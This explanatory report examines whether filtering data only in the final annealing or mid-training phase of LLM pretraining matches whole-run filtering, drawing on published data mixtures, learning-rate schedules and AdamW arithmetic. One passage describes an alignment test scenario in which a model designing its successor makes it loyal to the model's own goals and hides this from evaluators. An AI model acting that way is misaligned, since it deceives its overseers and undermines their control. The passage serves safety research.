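# Can curated data at the end of pretraining replace filtering the whole run?

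## What are annealing, mid-training and data filtering?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train one in stages. The longest stage, pretraining, uses a very large corpus, most of it from the web. Near the end of pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data, and this last phase is called annealing or mid-training. Data filtering means removing text before the model trains on it, either because the text is poor or because the developer does not want the model to learn what it contains. Curating only the last phase therefore leaves the data in the rest of pretraining unfiltered.

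### Training by prediction

The network reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens for all but the smallest model. At each position in a document the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and training then looks at the token that actually comes next. The error at that position, called the loss, is

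loss = −log p(next token).

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example "So long and thanks for". A model that gives the correct continuation, "all", a probability of 0.44 has a loss of about 0.82 (with natural logarithms). If it gave "all" a probability of only 0.08, the loss would be about 2.5. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next word in the text.

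What the model predicts depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. After each batch of text the training program computes the gradient, which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient.

The factor η is the learning rate. If η is a tenth as large, the same gradient moves the weights a tenth as far. Optimizers used in practice, such as AdamW, rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still scales the step. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and can later resume training from it on the same or different data.

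The learning rate changes over a run according to a schedule. Mid-training work tends to use one called warmup-stable-decay, which Kotha and Liang (2026) describe in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. The rate rises linearly for a short time, stays level for a long plateau, then falls sharply and linearly at the end. The more traditional schedule lowers the rate slowly, along a cosine curve or a straight line, over nearly the whole run. During the sharp fall in warmup-stable-decay, the loss drops much faster than on the plateau, so developers save their best text for that phase.

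### Annealing and mid-training

Strictly, annealing means lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, but the word is also used for the phase in which this happens. Mid-training is a separate stage after the main phase, with a new data mixture and often a learning rate that rises again before it decays. *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on improving this stage with reinforcement learning, uses the two terms interchangeably and characterises the stage by a shift towards high-quality data and a decaying learning rate.

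The switch to mid-training data and the start of the learning rate decay don't have to happen at the same time. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses γ(t) for the share of mid-training tokens in the batch at step t. In the simplest pipeline, γ jumps from 0 to 1 all at once. In all 19 of the paper's sweeps over the timing of the decay, the lowest final loss on the mid-training data came from introducing the new data well before lowering the rate. The largest K2-Horizon model held a constant rate through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, then trained on about 1.9 trillion curated tokens in four stages, with the rate falling to 10% of its peak during the first stage.

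Researchers disagree on what mid-training means and how it relates to annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that midtraining "lacks a standard definition" and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that three model reports used the word differently. For phi-3.5 it meant a phase for adding multilingual text and long documents, for Yi-Lightning a transition with controlled shifts in the data, and for OLMo 2 a combination of learning-rate annealing and data mixing. The survey itself treats annealing as part of mid-training, whereas another survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), describes mid-training as several successive "annealing-style phases".

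Papers on filtering also use these terms inconsistently. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), which filtered biology text out of a model's training data, calls its last 50 billion tokens an annealing phase and adds in a footnote that such a stage is also commonly called "midtraining". *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), which filtered text about AI systems, has a last stage of the same length and calls it midtraining. It also uses "pretraining data" for all the unstructured text a model sees before post-training. A paper that reports filtering pretraining data may therefore have filtered both the main phase and the last stage, so readers have to check the set-up.

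In this report, "final phase" means the last part of base-model training, on a curated mixture, whatever name a paper gives it, and "main phase" means everything before the mixture changes. The final phase is short. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a main phase of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining and another 50 to 100 billion of training on long documents. The final phase is therefore roughly 3% of the total. In the smaller experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, it was 50 billion tokens out of 550 billion, or 9%.

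Midtraining differs from continued pretraining and post-training. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing checkpoint, typically switching entirely to text from one domain, such as law or medicine. Midtraining, as Liu and colleagues use the word, keeps some general text in the mixture, though they concede that in practice the difference is largely one of degree. Post-training comes after the final phase, when developers teach the finished base model to follow instructions, prefer some answers over others and complete tasks, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

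### Removing a topic and selecting for quality

The filter that takes the least compute is a keyword blocklist, which flags any document that contains certain terms. It makes crude mistakes, because a news report about a vaccine shares much of its vocabulary with a laboratory protocol. A classifier is more accurate but takes more compute to run over a whole corpus. It is a small model, trained on labelled examples, that scores how likely each document is to belong to the unwanted class.

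O'Brien and colleagues combined a blocklist with a classifier. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers, and sent any document containing at least two of those terms to the classifier. More than 90% of documents didn't reach it. Their stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. In the final phase, the strict version removed 9.36% of documents and the combined version removed 4.96%, so the classifier would have kept almost half of what the blocklist flagged. To keep the amount of training equal, a team that filters has to add other documents or repeat some of the remaining ones.

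Filters can remove individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens to remove medical knowledge. They found that this reduced medical capability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to harmless capabilities.

All of these remove a topic. Developers can use the same tools to select for quality instead. A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles text that developers already trust; Jurafsky and Martin mention Wikipedia and books as common examples. An excellent virology paper would pass a quality filter but fail a biosecurity filter. The Olmo 3 team sorted web text into 24 topics and, separately, into 20 quality tiers.

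The axes are not fully independent. *Organize the Web* (2025), a study that sorted web pages by topic and format, showed that a quality classifier also changes the mix of topics, because it rates some subjects higher than others. A curated mixture may therefore lose or gain a topic by accident. In the two filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist of biology terms flagged 8.42% of documents in the main corpus and 9.36% in the curated one, while Tice and colleagues' blocklist of AI terms flagged 9.30% of the main data and 7.88% of the final-phase data. Both differences are small, and neither curated mixture came close to excluding its topic, so a developer who wants a subject out of the final phase has to remove it deliberately.

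The opposite intervention is upweighting, which means showing the model a source more often than its natural share of the corpus would dictate. Developers routinely do this in the final phase, especially with mathematics and code.

### The four possible designs

A developer can keep or remove the target text in each of the two phases, so there are four ways to train a model.

| | Final phase contains the target text | Final phase filtered |
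|---|---|---|
| **Main phase contains the target text** | No filtering (the baseline) | **Final-phase filtering** |
| **Main phase filtered** | Main-phase filtering only: the model first meets the text late | **Whole-run filtering** |

If s(t) is the share of target text in the batch at step t, whole-run filtering holds s at zero from the first step to the last. Final-phase filtering leaves s at its natural level until the mixture changes and sets it to zero from then on. (In practice no filter reaches zero, since every filter misses some documents.)

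Final-phase filtering is attractive mostly because it takes less computation to change the filter. Screening text takes little computation in either case. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used under 1% of the computation that training did. But a developer who wants to change a whole-run filter has to train again from random weights, and Tice and colleagues put each of their full runs at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. A final phase starts from a saved checkpoint and, in a set-up like theirs, covers about a tenth of the tokens. A developer could try several filters on one main phase, or apply a filter to a model whose main phase ended before anyone thought of the risk.

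Whether the cheap design can stand in for the expensive one depends on three of the four cells. Suppose a test of the unwanted knowledge gives accuracy A for the unfiltered model, F for the one with a filtered final phase and W for the one with whole-run filtering. The fraction of the full effect that late filtering achieves is

(A − F) / (A − W).

With made-up scores of 50%, 45% and 30%, it would be a quarter. The main comparisons in O'Brien et al. and Tice et al. are between an unfiltered model and models filtered in both phases, so they provide A and W but not F.

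Even a good value of this fraction would leave open how easily the removed knowledge can be restored, because two models can score the same on a test while one needs much less further training to get the knowledge back. The amount of training it takes to restore a removed capability is called tamper resistance, and it matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and modify.

### Knowledge and dispositions

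Developers filter data for two different purposes. One is to keep a model from knowing something. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, such as which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer is harmless, but it serves as proxy knowledge because a model that knows such things tends to know more dangerous things as well. Knowledge here means facts and skills that a model can use when asked. Researchers measure it by the model's accuracy on questions or its loss on text about the subject.

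The other purpose is to change a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it could do several things. In one of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Neither option takes more expertise than the other. The researchers count how often the model picks the second kind of answer across thousands of scenarios. They use the term "alignment prior" for a base model's underlying tendency when a prompt casts it in a given role.

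A single filter can change both a model's disposition and its knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on data without toxic text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

Knowledge and propensities may respond differently to filtering. Removing biology text worked well in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, but when other groups removed toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model can learn a precise fact only from a small set of documents, so removing them keeps the model from learning it, whereas a propensity such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request needs no precise information and can emerge from almost any text. Their hypothesis concerns what to filter rather than when.

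By the start of the final phase, a fact from the main phase is already in the weights, and there is no obvious reason why leaving its sources out of the last few per cent of training would remove it, beyond ordinary forgetting. A disposition seems easier to change late, since the model can already represent both courses of action and only the balance between them has to shift. But if the disposition came from diffuse hints throughout the corpus, withholding a few of them at the end might do very little, and adding text that shows the wanted behaviour may work better. Only experiments on trained models can settle these questions.

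Does a model trained on the target text throughout the main phase, but not in the final phase, end up with the same knowledge and dispositions as a model never trained on it? If not, how much of the effect of filtering the whole run does filtering only the final phase achieve, and does that share differ between knowledge and dispositions?

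## What do developers put into the final phase, and what does that leave out?

Developers fill the final phase mostly with mathematics, code, academic writing and question-and-answer text. They choose this data to improve the model's abilities, not to prevent it from learning about particular subjects. This leaves out much ordinary web text, but scientific text tends to make up a larger share of the data than in earlier phases, and hazardous science may well do so too.

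### Llama 3 and OLMo 2

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta trained the largest on 15.6 trillion tokens. Over the last 40 million tokens, it lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and increased the share of data from very high-quality sources. It had found that small amounts of good code and mathematics helped at this stage. Meta then averaged checkpoints from this phase to produce the final base model.

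The figure of 40 million tokens for the final phase may be a misprint. Meta's batches held 16 million tokens by the end of the run, so the phase would have lasted two and a half gradient steps, leaving hardly any checkpoints to average. When Meta annealed a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model to grade new datasets, it used 40 billion tokens. Even 40 billion would be only about 0.3% of the run.

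Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data so that it could measure how well the model handled unfamiliar problems. It also tested annealing on the training problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). This raised the 8B model's scores on held-back problems by 24.0% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH. The 405B model gained almost nothing, which Meta attributed to the model's existing reasoning ability. A final phase that raises a small model's scores may therefore do little for a large one.

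*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller recipe for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The main-phase corpus held 3.9 trillion tokens. For the final phase, the team built a pool of about 843 billion tokens, called Dolmino Mix 1124, and drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from it. They trained the 7B model on the 50-billion-token sample in three separate runs from the same checkpoint, each with the documents in a different order, and averaged the three resulting models.

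| Source | Main phase | 50B sample | 300B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 95.2% | 47.2% | 51.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.6% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Instructions with answers | – | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Academic papers | 1.5% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | – | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Source code and STEM preprints | 2.6% | – | – |

The average score over ten benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 62.9 for the 7B model, from 58.9 to 68.3 for the 13B model and from 66.3 to 73.3 for the 32B model. The gains were uneven. The 7B model's score on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 24.1 to 67.5, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, rose from 59.8 to 63.7. Unlike Meta, Walsh and colleagues included GSM8K's training problems in the mixture, along with thousands of copies with the numbers changed, so part of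 the GSM8K gain comes from practice on the same kind of problem.

Some of the improvement did not come from the choice of data. The team ran several trial final phases of 50 billion tokens each, starting from a 7B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. In one trial, they kept the main-phase mixture and only lowered the learning rate.

| | Multiple-choice tasks | Generative tasks | MMLU | 200 GSM8K problems |
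|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final phase | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| After annealing on the main-phase mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| After annealing on filtered web text, reference works, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Lowering the learning rate on the old data produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on multiple-choice tasks, and 2.0 of the 3.3 gained on MMLU. On GSM8K, the new data accounts for the whole gain. With only 200 problems, the dip from 28.5 to 27.0 on the old data is noise. Anyone who credits curation with all of a model's improvement during the final phase will overestimate what curation did for general knowledge.

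Targeted text can improve a model quickly when the learning rate is falling. In one of the short annealing runs used to grade datasets, the team mixed about 200 million tokens of mathematics with nearly twice as much web text. The score on the 200 problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5, while MMLU rose only from 59.8 to 60.1. When mathematics made up only about a tenth of the mixture, the score on those problems still reached 61.0.

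### Recipes from Olmo 3 onwards

Ettinger and colleagues kept this layout for Olmo 3. Their 100-billion-token mixture combines the best of the main-phase text with a large amount of material written as tasks: mathematics and coding problems, general-knowledge questions, and instructions to follow. The next stage, which trains on long documents, includes more of the same mixture.

On the team's own test suite, the 32B model scores 61.9 in mathematics, compared with 53.9 for the OLMo 2 model of the same size, and 39.7 in coding, compared with 20.5. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scores 53.8, compared with 62.2. A newer recipe can therefore do much better on the skills its developers targeted and worse on medical knowledge. The two models also differ in their main-phase data, so these scores can't show how much the final phase contributed.

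Developers can reuse a data mixture that another team has published. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a final phase that used three variants of the Olmo 3 mixture. The first is the original, the second includes the full version of a web crawl heavy in science and engineering, and the third, the largest at about 104 billion tokens, adds further reasoning data. The developers trained a separate copy of the model on each variant, lowering the learning rate linearly, and then averaged the three copies. The averaged model did better than any of the three. A team that reuses a mixture also inherits whatever the original curators left out or let through.

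The Marin project's retrospective on its 8B model describes training phases that the team improvised as deadlines shifted and new data came out. The team was running short of time after 11.1 trillion tokens, so it began a second "cooldown" (another word for annealing), which lasted 1.65 trillion tokens and included datasets that hadn't existed during the first.

The final phase can also be a large part of the run. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, trained two models named Loopie, which apply each layer of the network twice. In the main phase the models went four times through about 570 billion tokens of web text that was already of high quality, or 2.28 trillion tokens in all. An annealing phase of about 1.26 trillion tokens followed:

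| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-style questions and answers, mostly STEM, code and mathematics | 351B | 27.8% |
| Synthetic scientific reasoning, scientific code and textbooks | 277B | 21.9% |
| Code | 262B | 20.7% |
| Web pages rephrased by a language model | 222B | 17.6% |
| Mathematics from the web | 126B | 10.0% |
| Other high-quality web pages | 25B | 2.0% |

Gao and colleagues call this phase annealing, but they keep the learning rate at its peak after the warm-up so that the best data changes the weights as much as possible. A phase called "annealing" in a 2026 report may therefore be long, and its learning rate may not fall.

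*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. The main phase used 23.8 trillion tokens, and the final phase used 950 billion in two stages. In the first stage, of 850 billion tokens, 45% of the text taught coding, 30% taught intermediate and advanced STEM, and 15% taught general knowledge. The other 10% was good main-phase text, replayed to keep the model from forgetting. The second stage used 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. Half of them came from books, research articles and code repositories, 15% from synthetic long-document tasks, and 35% from replay of earlier data.

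Reflection raised the learning rate again at the start of each stage, but only to 5% of its main-phase peak. In its trials, that rate gave the best balance between learning the new material and retaining the old.

### Why developers save the best text for last

Good text is scarce. Wikipedia and Wikibooks came to 3.7 billion tokens in the OLMo 2 corpus. Walsh and colleagues would have had to repeat them about 75 times to make them 7% of the whole main phase, their share of the 50-billion-token sample. In the short final phase, a single pass was enough. Web pages that pass a strict filter are also limited. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That is 3.8 trillion tokens, far less than Beam's main phase used. They also cite earlier work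 in which repeating data brought diminishing returns after about four passes.

Models still learn something from the broad text that fails such filters, and Mohri and colleagues tried to measure how much. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, which ranged from about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They also compared the smallest sample with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter checked only for common English words and kept 50.4% of the tokens, while the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1%. They trained each model on its data for many passes and looked for the lowest loss each dataset could produce, however much computation that took. They measured this loss on three collections of cleaner text, which if anything favoured the filtered data.

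With little computation, models trained on the raw text did worst. But after enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the raw text than with any of the five filtered versions. Large models also eventually did better when the researchers added other web documents with the words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

The compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises quickly as the corpus grows. A 1B model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to reach that point, but about ten passes over the 10-billion-token sample. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers extrapolate that it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain useful wherever compute is the bottleneck,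 as it currently is everywhere.

Reflection found a similar trend while choosing data for Beam. It sorted English web text into 20 quality tiers and trained models of increasing size on the best few. The smallest models did best on the top three tiers and the largest on the top six. Reflection kept the top nine because the real run would be far bigger than any trial. Two teams using different methods thus found that the best filter gets looser as training grows, which supports using broad data in the main phase.

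Mohri and colleagues kept the data mixture fixed throughout training, so their result doesn't show that a broad main phase with a curated ending beats other arrangements. They didn't study post-training either, and all their models were dense, meaning they use every weight for every token, while Beam and Loopie use only some. They also warn that text which states falsehoods in the style of good sources could do real harm, though a brief search found little of it in Common Crawl. Most importantly, they measured loss on ordinary good text, not what a model learns about a dangerous subject. If large models can learn from shuffled web pages, they can presumably learn from the intact virology papers in an unfiltered main phase. The same result would then be a reason both to keep broad text for the sake of ability and to worry about leaving hazardous text in it.

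### What the mixtures leave out

Walsh and colleagues cut their web text for the final phase from 3.71 trillion tokens to 752 billion, about a fifth. Each page had to pass two classifiers. One was trained with text from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions with answers as its examples of good text. The other scores pages from 0 to 5 for academic subject matter and polished writing, and the team required at least 2. Both favour clear or academic writing, and neither checks for dangerous content, though they would probably reject a badly written forum thread about explosives.

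The other sources support the same conclusion. Academic papers rose from 1.5% of the main phase to 5.9% of the 50-billion sample and 19.4% of the 300-billion one. General source code disappeared from the final phase, though nobody thinks the team removed it because it was hazardous.

Quality filters can strongly favour science, as Reflection's did in Beam's main phase, and the same mechanism applies in the final phase. After removing duplicates, Reflection had 47.0 trillion tokens of general English web text and 4.0 trillion of web text on STEM subjects. Its quality filters kept 14% of the general text and 57% of the STEM text. Reflection favoured STEM deliberately. In its tests, a standard set of filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of each of its finished collections of technical web text. Whether science gains or loses therefore depends on the filter, and developers who want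 capable models have strong reason to choose one that keeps it.

Synthetic data can bring dangerous material into training by a route that a filter on web pages doesn't cover. For Beam's final phase, Reflection turned research papers into self-contained exercises that bring out specialised intermediate steps papers tend to skip, and it paid particular attention to subjects with little coverage. Loopie's mixture includes questions and answers that other language models generated from advanced scientific documents. These methods produce good teaching material, and they would work just as well on a paper about a dangerous pathogen. Screening for a subject therefore has to cover the source documents and the generated text as well as the web pages.

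Developers deliberately exclude mostly test questions, personal information, and abusive or sexual content. Meta left out benchmark training sets, websites it judged likely to hold unsafe content or a lot of personal information, and sites known for adult content. It also counted obscene words to catch adult sites that its lists had missed. Reflection filtered sexual and similar content out of Beam's pretraining data and removed sensitive personal information. According to its report, Reflection is leaving the detection of individual kinds of harm to future data filtering. It relies on post-training to teach the model to refuse to help with weapons.

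Both companies apply these filters to the main corpus, so they remove the text they most want to exclude before the final phase. Meta's list of harmful websites might exclude some dangerous instructions, but it blocks whole sites, so a hazardous paper on a respectable publisher's site would presumably stay. O'Brien and colleagues' subject filter would have checked the paper itself.

### How much exposure a late filter removes

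Suppose the main phase has N₁ tokens, of which a share f₁ concerns the unwanted subject, and the final phase has N₂ tokens with a share f₂. A perfect filter on the final phase alone then removes this fraction of the model's total exposure to the subject:

f₂N₂ / (f₁N₁ + f₂N₂).

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on 500 billion tokens in the main phase and 50 billion in the final phase. Their blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. If the same shares hold for tokens, the main phase contains 42.1 billion flagged tokens and the final phase 4.7 billion. Filtering only the final phase would then remove about a tenth of the flagged tokens, and the model would still train on the other 42.1 billion.

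If a subject is equally common in both phases, the fraction is simply the final phase's share of all tokens, and that varies enormously.

| Run | Main phase | Final phase | Final phase as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 15.6T | 40M | 0.0003% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9T | 50B | 1.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9T | 150B | 2.5% |
| Beam | 23.8T | 950B | 3.8% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 500B | 50B | 9.1% |
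| Marin 8B (second cooldown) | 11.1T | 1.65T | 13% |
| Loopie | 2.28T | 1.26T | 36% |

Meta reports that Llama 3's final phase used 40 million tokens, which is under three millionths of the run, so a filter applied only in that phase could remove almost nothing. If the figure were 40 billion, the phase would be about a quarter of one per cent of the run. For Loopie, a late filter could reach more than a third of the training text.

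Upweighting a source in the final phase changes how much a late filter can remove. One of the final-phase runs behind the 13B OLMo 2 model used the 300-billion-token sample, which contained about 58 billion tokens of academic papers. The main phase of 5 trillion tokens would have included about 75 billion if papers made up their usual 1.5% of the corpus. The final phase supplied about 44% of this run's academic papers but under 6% of its tokens. If the unwanted subject appears mainly in papers, a late filter on such a mixture would remove far more of it than the length of the phase suggests. But much of what it removed would be material the curators had added by upweighting papers.

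These sums count every token equally, but late tokens probably influence the finished model more than early ones. Suppose, very crudely, that influence adds up and that each flagged token in the final phase has w times as much influence as one in the main phase. The final phase would then supply half of the total influence in O'Brien and colleagues' set-up if w were 9. For Llama 3, w would have to be about 390,000, or about 390 if the final phase really had 40 billion tokens.

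## Why does text seen last count for more than its share?

Text seen late in a training run has an advantage over earlier text because less training follows that could overwrite what the model learned from it. A falling learning rate reduces this advantage by making each late update smaller. The influence of late text depends on both effects, and the most influential part of a run often comes some way before the end. Leaving a document out of the last batches doesn't push the model in the opposite direction, because a missing document causes no update.

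### The fast fall in loss

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) introduced the warmup-stable-decay schedule in *MiniCPM*, a report on two small models with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters. They wanted a schedule that, unlike a cosine curve, didn't require them to fix the length of the run in advance. A developer can take any checkpoint from the schedule's long plateau and either lower the learning rate over a short stretch to get a finished model or keep training at the full rate.

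In tests on models of 36 million parameters, the loss fell slowly during the learning-rate plateau and stayed above that of a cosine run. Once the decay began, the loss quickly dropped to or below the level of a cosine run of the same length. A decay over 10% of the tokens was enough for the best result, while 2.5% was too short.

Oddly, the weights change less during this fast improvement than on the plateau, where the loss hardly falls. In the 2.4B model, the largest change in any weight between checkpoints closely followed the learning rate, so it shrank during the decay. In a separate 0.2B model, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions once the decay had begun.

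Kotha and Liang explain this with an image from earlier work, in which the loss is a valley with a river along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the valley's sides while it drifts downstream. Lowering the rate lets it sink to the valley floor, and the loss then drops to reflect how far downstream it has come. Much of the sudden improvement therefore comes from progress made while the learning rate was still high.

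The loss falls during learning-rate decay on any text, including the main-phase mixture. This weakens a common argument for saving the best text for last, that a model must learn the most from text it sees while the loss is falling fastest. In the OLMo 2 trials, lowering the learning rate while training only on the main-phase mixture produced most of the gain on multiple-choice tasks. Measuring what late text contributes therefore requires changing the text while keeping the schedule fixed.

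Hu and colleagues did this, and then fine-tuned all the models on instructions:

| Model | Text during the decay | Fine-tuning tokens | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4B | Main-phase data | 4B | 40.0 | 44.6 | 27.7 |
| 2.4B | Curated and instruction data mixed in | 4B | 52.6 | 50.9 | 42.3 |
| 1.2B | Main-phase data | 6B | 40.9 | 47.9 | 34.2 |
| 1.2B | Main-phase data | 12B | 41.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 |
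| 1.2B | Curated and instruction data mixed in | 6B | 49.1 | 49.6 | 31.8 |

Doubling the smaller model's fine-tuning had almost no effect, whereas adding similar data to the decay phase raised its C-Eval score by eight points and lowered its GSM8K score slightly. But the models with the richer decay phase were also trained on good text that the others never received, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

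### What the learning rate does to late text

Kotha and Liang controlled the amount of text more tightly. They trained 150-million-parameter models on about 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens from a target domain (mathematics, code or instruction following). They measured data efficiency, which is how many times more target text the weaker method would need to match the stronger method's loss on that domain.

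Kotha and Liang's fine-tuning baseline finished one cosine learning-rate schedule on general web text, then reset the optimizer and started a second schedule on the target text. Their mid-training baseline used a single warmup-stable-decay schedule with the target text at the end. Mid-training was more efficient by a factor of 2.77 for instruction following, 6.37 for mathematics and 9.92 for code. Both methods put the target text last, so these factors don't measure the benefit of placing it there. Kotha and Liang think the gain probably comes from not resetting the optimizer and not having to raise the learning rate again.

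The length of the decay mattered even more. The best results came from decays over 5% to 10% of the run, and the researchers settled on 10%. For mathematics, this was about 28 times as data-efficient as lowering the learning rate over the whole run. This may be because the shorter decay keeps the rate higher while the model trains on the target text. That text, repeated 32 times, filled about the last 3% of the steps. The rate there averages about 1.6% of its peak with a linear decay over the whole run and about 16% with a decay over the last tenth, so the steps taken on the same text are about ten times as large.

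Even under the better schedule, training worked better when the target text wasn't all saved for the end. Mixing general text back into the last stage made the baseline 1.5 to 2.1 times as efficient. Also moving some of the target text into the first stage raised the gain to 2.5 times for mathematics and 4.8 times for instruction following, but gave no further improvement for code.

Saving text for the end can do harm under a cosine schedule. In early trials, Kotha and Liang found that putting target text at the end of a cosine run worked less well than spreading it evenly. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result from four runs, which tested two schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the extra data had the best benchmark score, 38.10, while cosine with the extra data scored slightly below cosine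 without it. Without the extra data, the choice of schedule made little difference to the final loss.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tested how the two schedules interact in more than 250 runs. One of the models had 630 million parameters and had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, which included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this stretch, the loss on mathematics was lowest if the mathematics started early, mixed with web text. Keeping the rate constant, with no other change, reversed the ranking of the data schedules, so the loss was lowest if all the mathematics came at the end.

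The paper describes a trade-off in which the model trains on earlier text at a higher learning rate, but more training follows that can weaken that text's effect. In the best runs, the learning rate decayed only during the last 10% to 40% of the period in which the model saw the new text.

*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) finds the same conflict when developers sort a whole corpus from worst to best. When the optimization was adapted to the order, 1.5B models trained on 30 billion tokens scored a modest 1.64% higher on average than models trained on the same text in shuffled order.

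### AdamW weights as a moving average

The trade-off has an exact form in AdamW, the optimizer that most language model developers use. At every step, AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly, which is called weight decay, and then moves them along the rescaled gradient. Let θ(t) be the weights after step t, η(t) the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay and u(t) the rescaled gradient. Then

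θ(t) = (1 − η(t)λ) θ(t−1) − η(t) u(t).

Putting the first step into the second gives

θ(2) = (1 − η(2)λ)(1 − η(1)λ) θ(0) − (1 − η(2)λ) η(1) u(1) − η(2) u(2).

The second step has shrunk the first update by the factor 1 − η(2)λ, and every later step shrinks it again. After T steps, the update from step i has the coefficient

η(i) × (1 − η(i+1)λ) × (1 − η(i+2)λ) × … × (1 − η(T)λ).

The coefficient on the update at step i is the learning rate at that step times all the later decay factors. Multiplying each coefficient by the weight decay λ gives c(i). The c(i) and the surviving fraction of the initial weights add up to 1, so the finished weights are a weighted average of the random starting weights and the rescaled updates. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) build on this view in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* and credit it to Wang and Aitchison.

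At a constant learning rate, each update's coefficient is slightly larger than the one before it because weight decay has shrunk it one fewer time, so the last batch counts most. If the learning rate falls to zero, the last coefficient is also zero. The largest coefficient then comes earlier, at the point where the learning rate starts to fall proportionally faster than weight decay shrinks the older updates.

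For a rate that falls in a straight line from η to zero over the whole run, a little calculus puts the peak at a fraction

1 − √τ, where τ = 1 / (ηλT),

of the way through. The quantity τ is roughly the share of the run over which the average reaches back. If τ is 0.01, the peak comes 90% of the way through; if τ is 0.1, it comes at 68%. A developer who changes the learning rate, the weight decay or the number of steps therefore also moves the place where text has the largest coefficient.

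### Training re-evaluation curves

A large coefficient doesn't guarantee that the finished model still fits the corresponding text. Bergsma and colleagues check this by running a finished model over all its training batches in their original order and recording the loss on each. The resulting training re-evaluation curve has a valley where the loss is lowest, and the batches there are the ones the model retained best.

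The curve helps predict where in the run good text should go. The researchers trained 610M-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in code. For each of three learning rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, the model that saw the mixture where the curve was lowest had the lowest loss on code.

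One of these schedules cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The ordinary training loss fell rapidly after the cut, but the best place for the code was before it. After the cut, the learning rate was too small for the model to retain much of the text it saw, so a rapid fall in loss does not necessarily mean that new text is being retained well.

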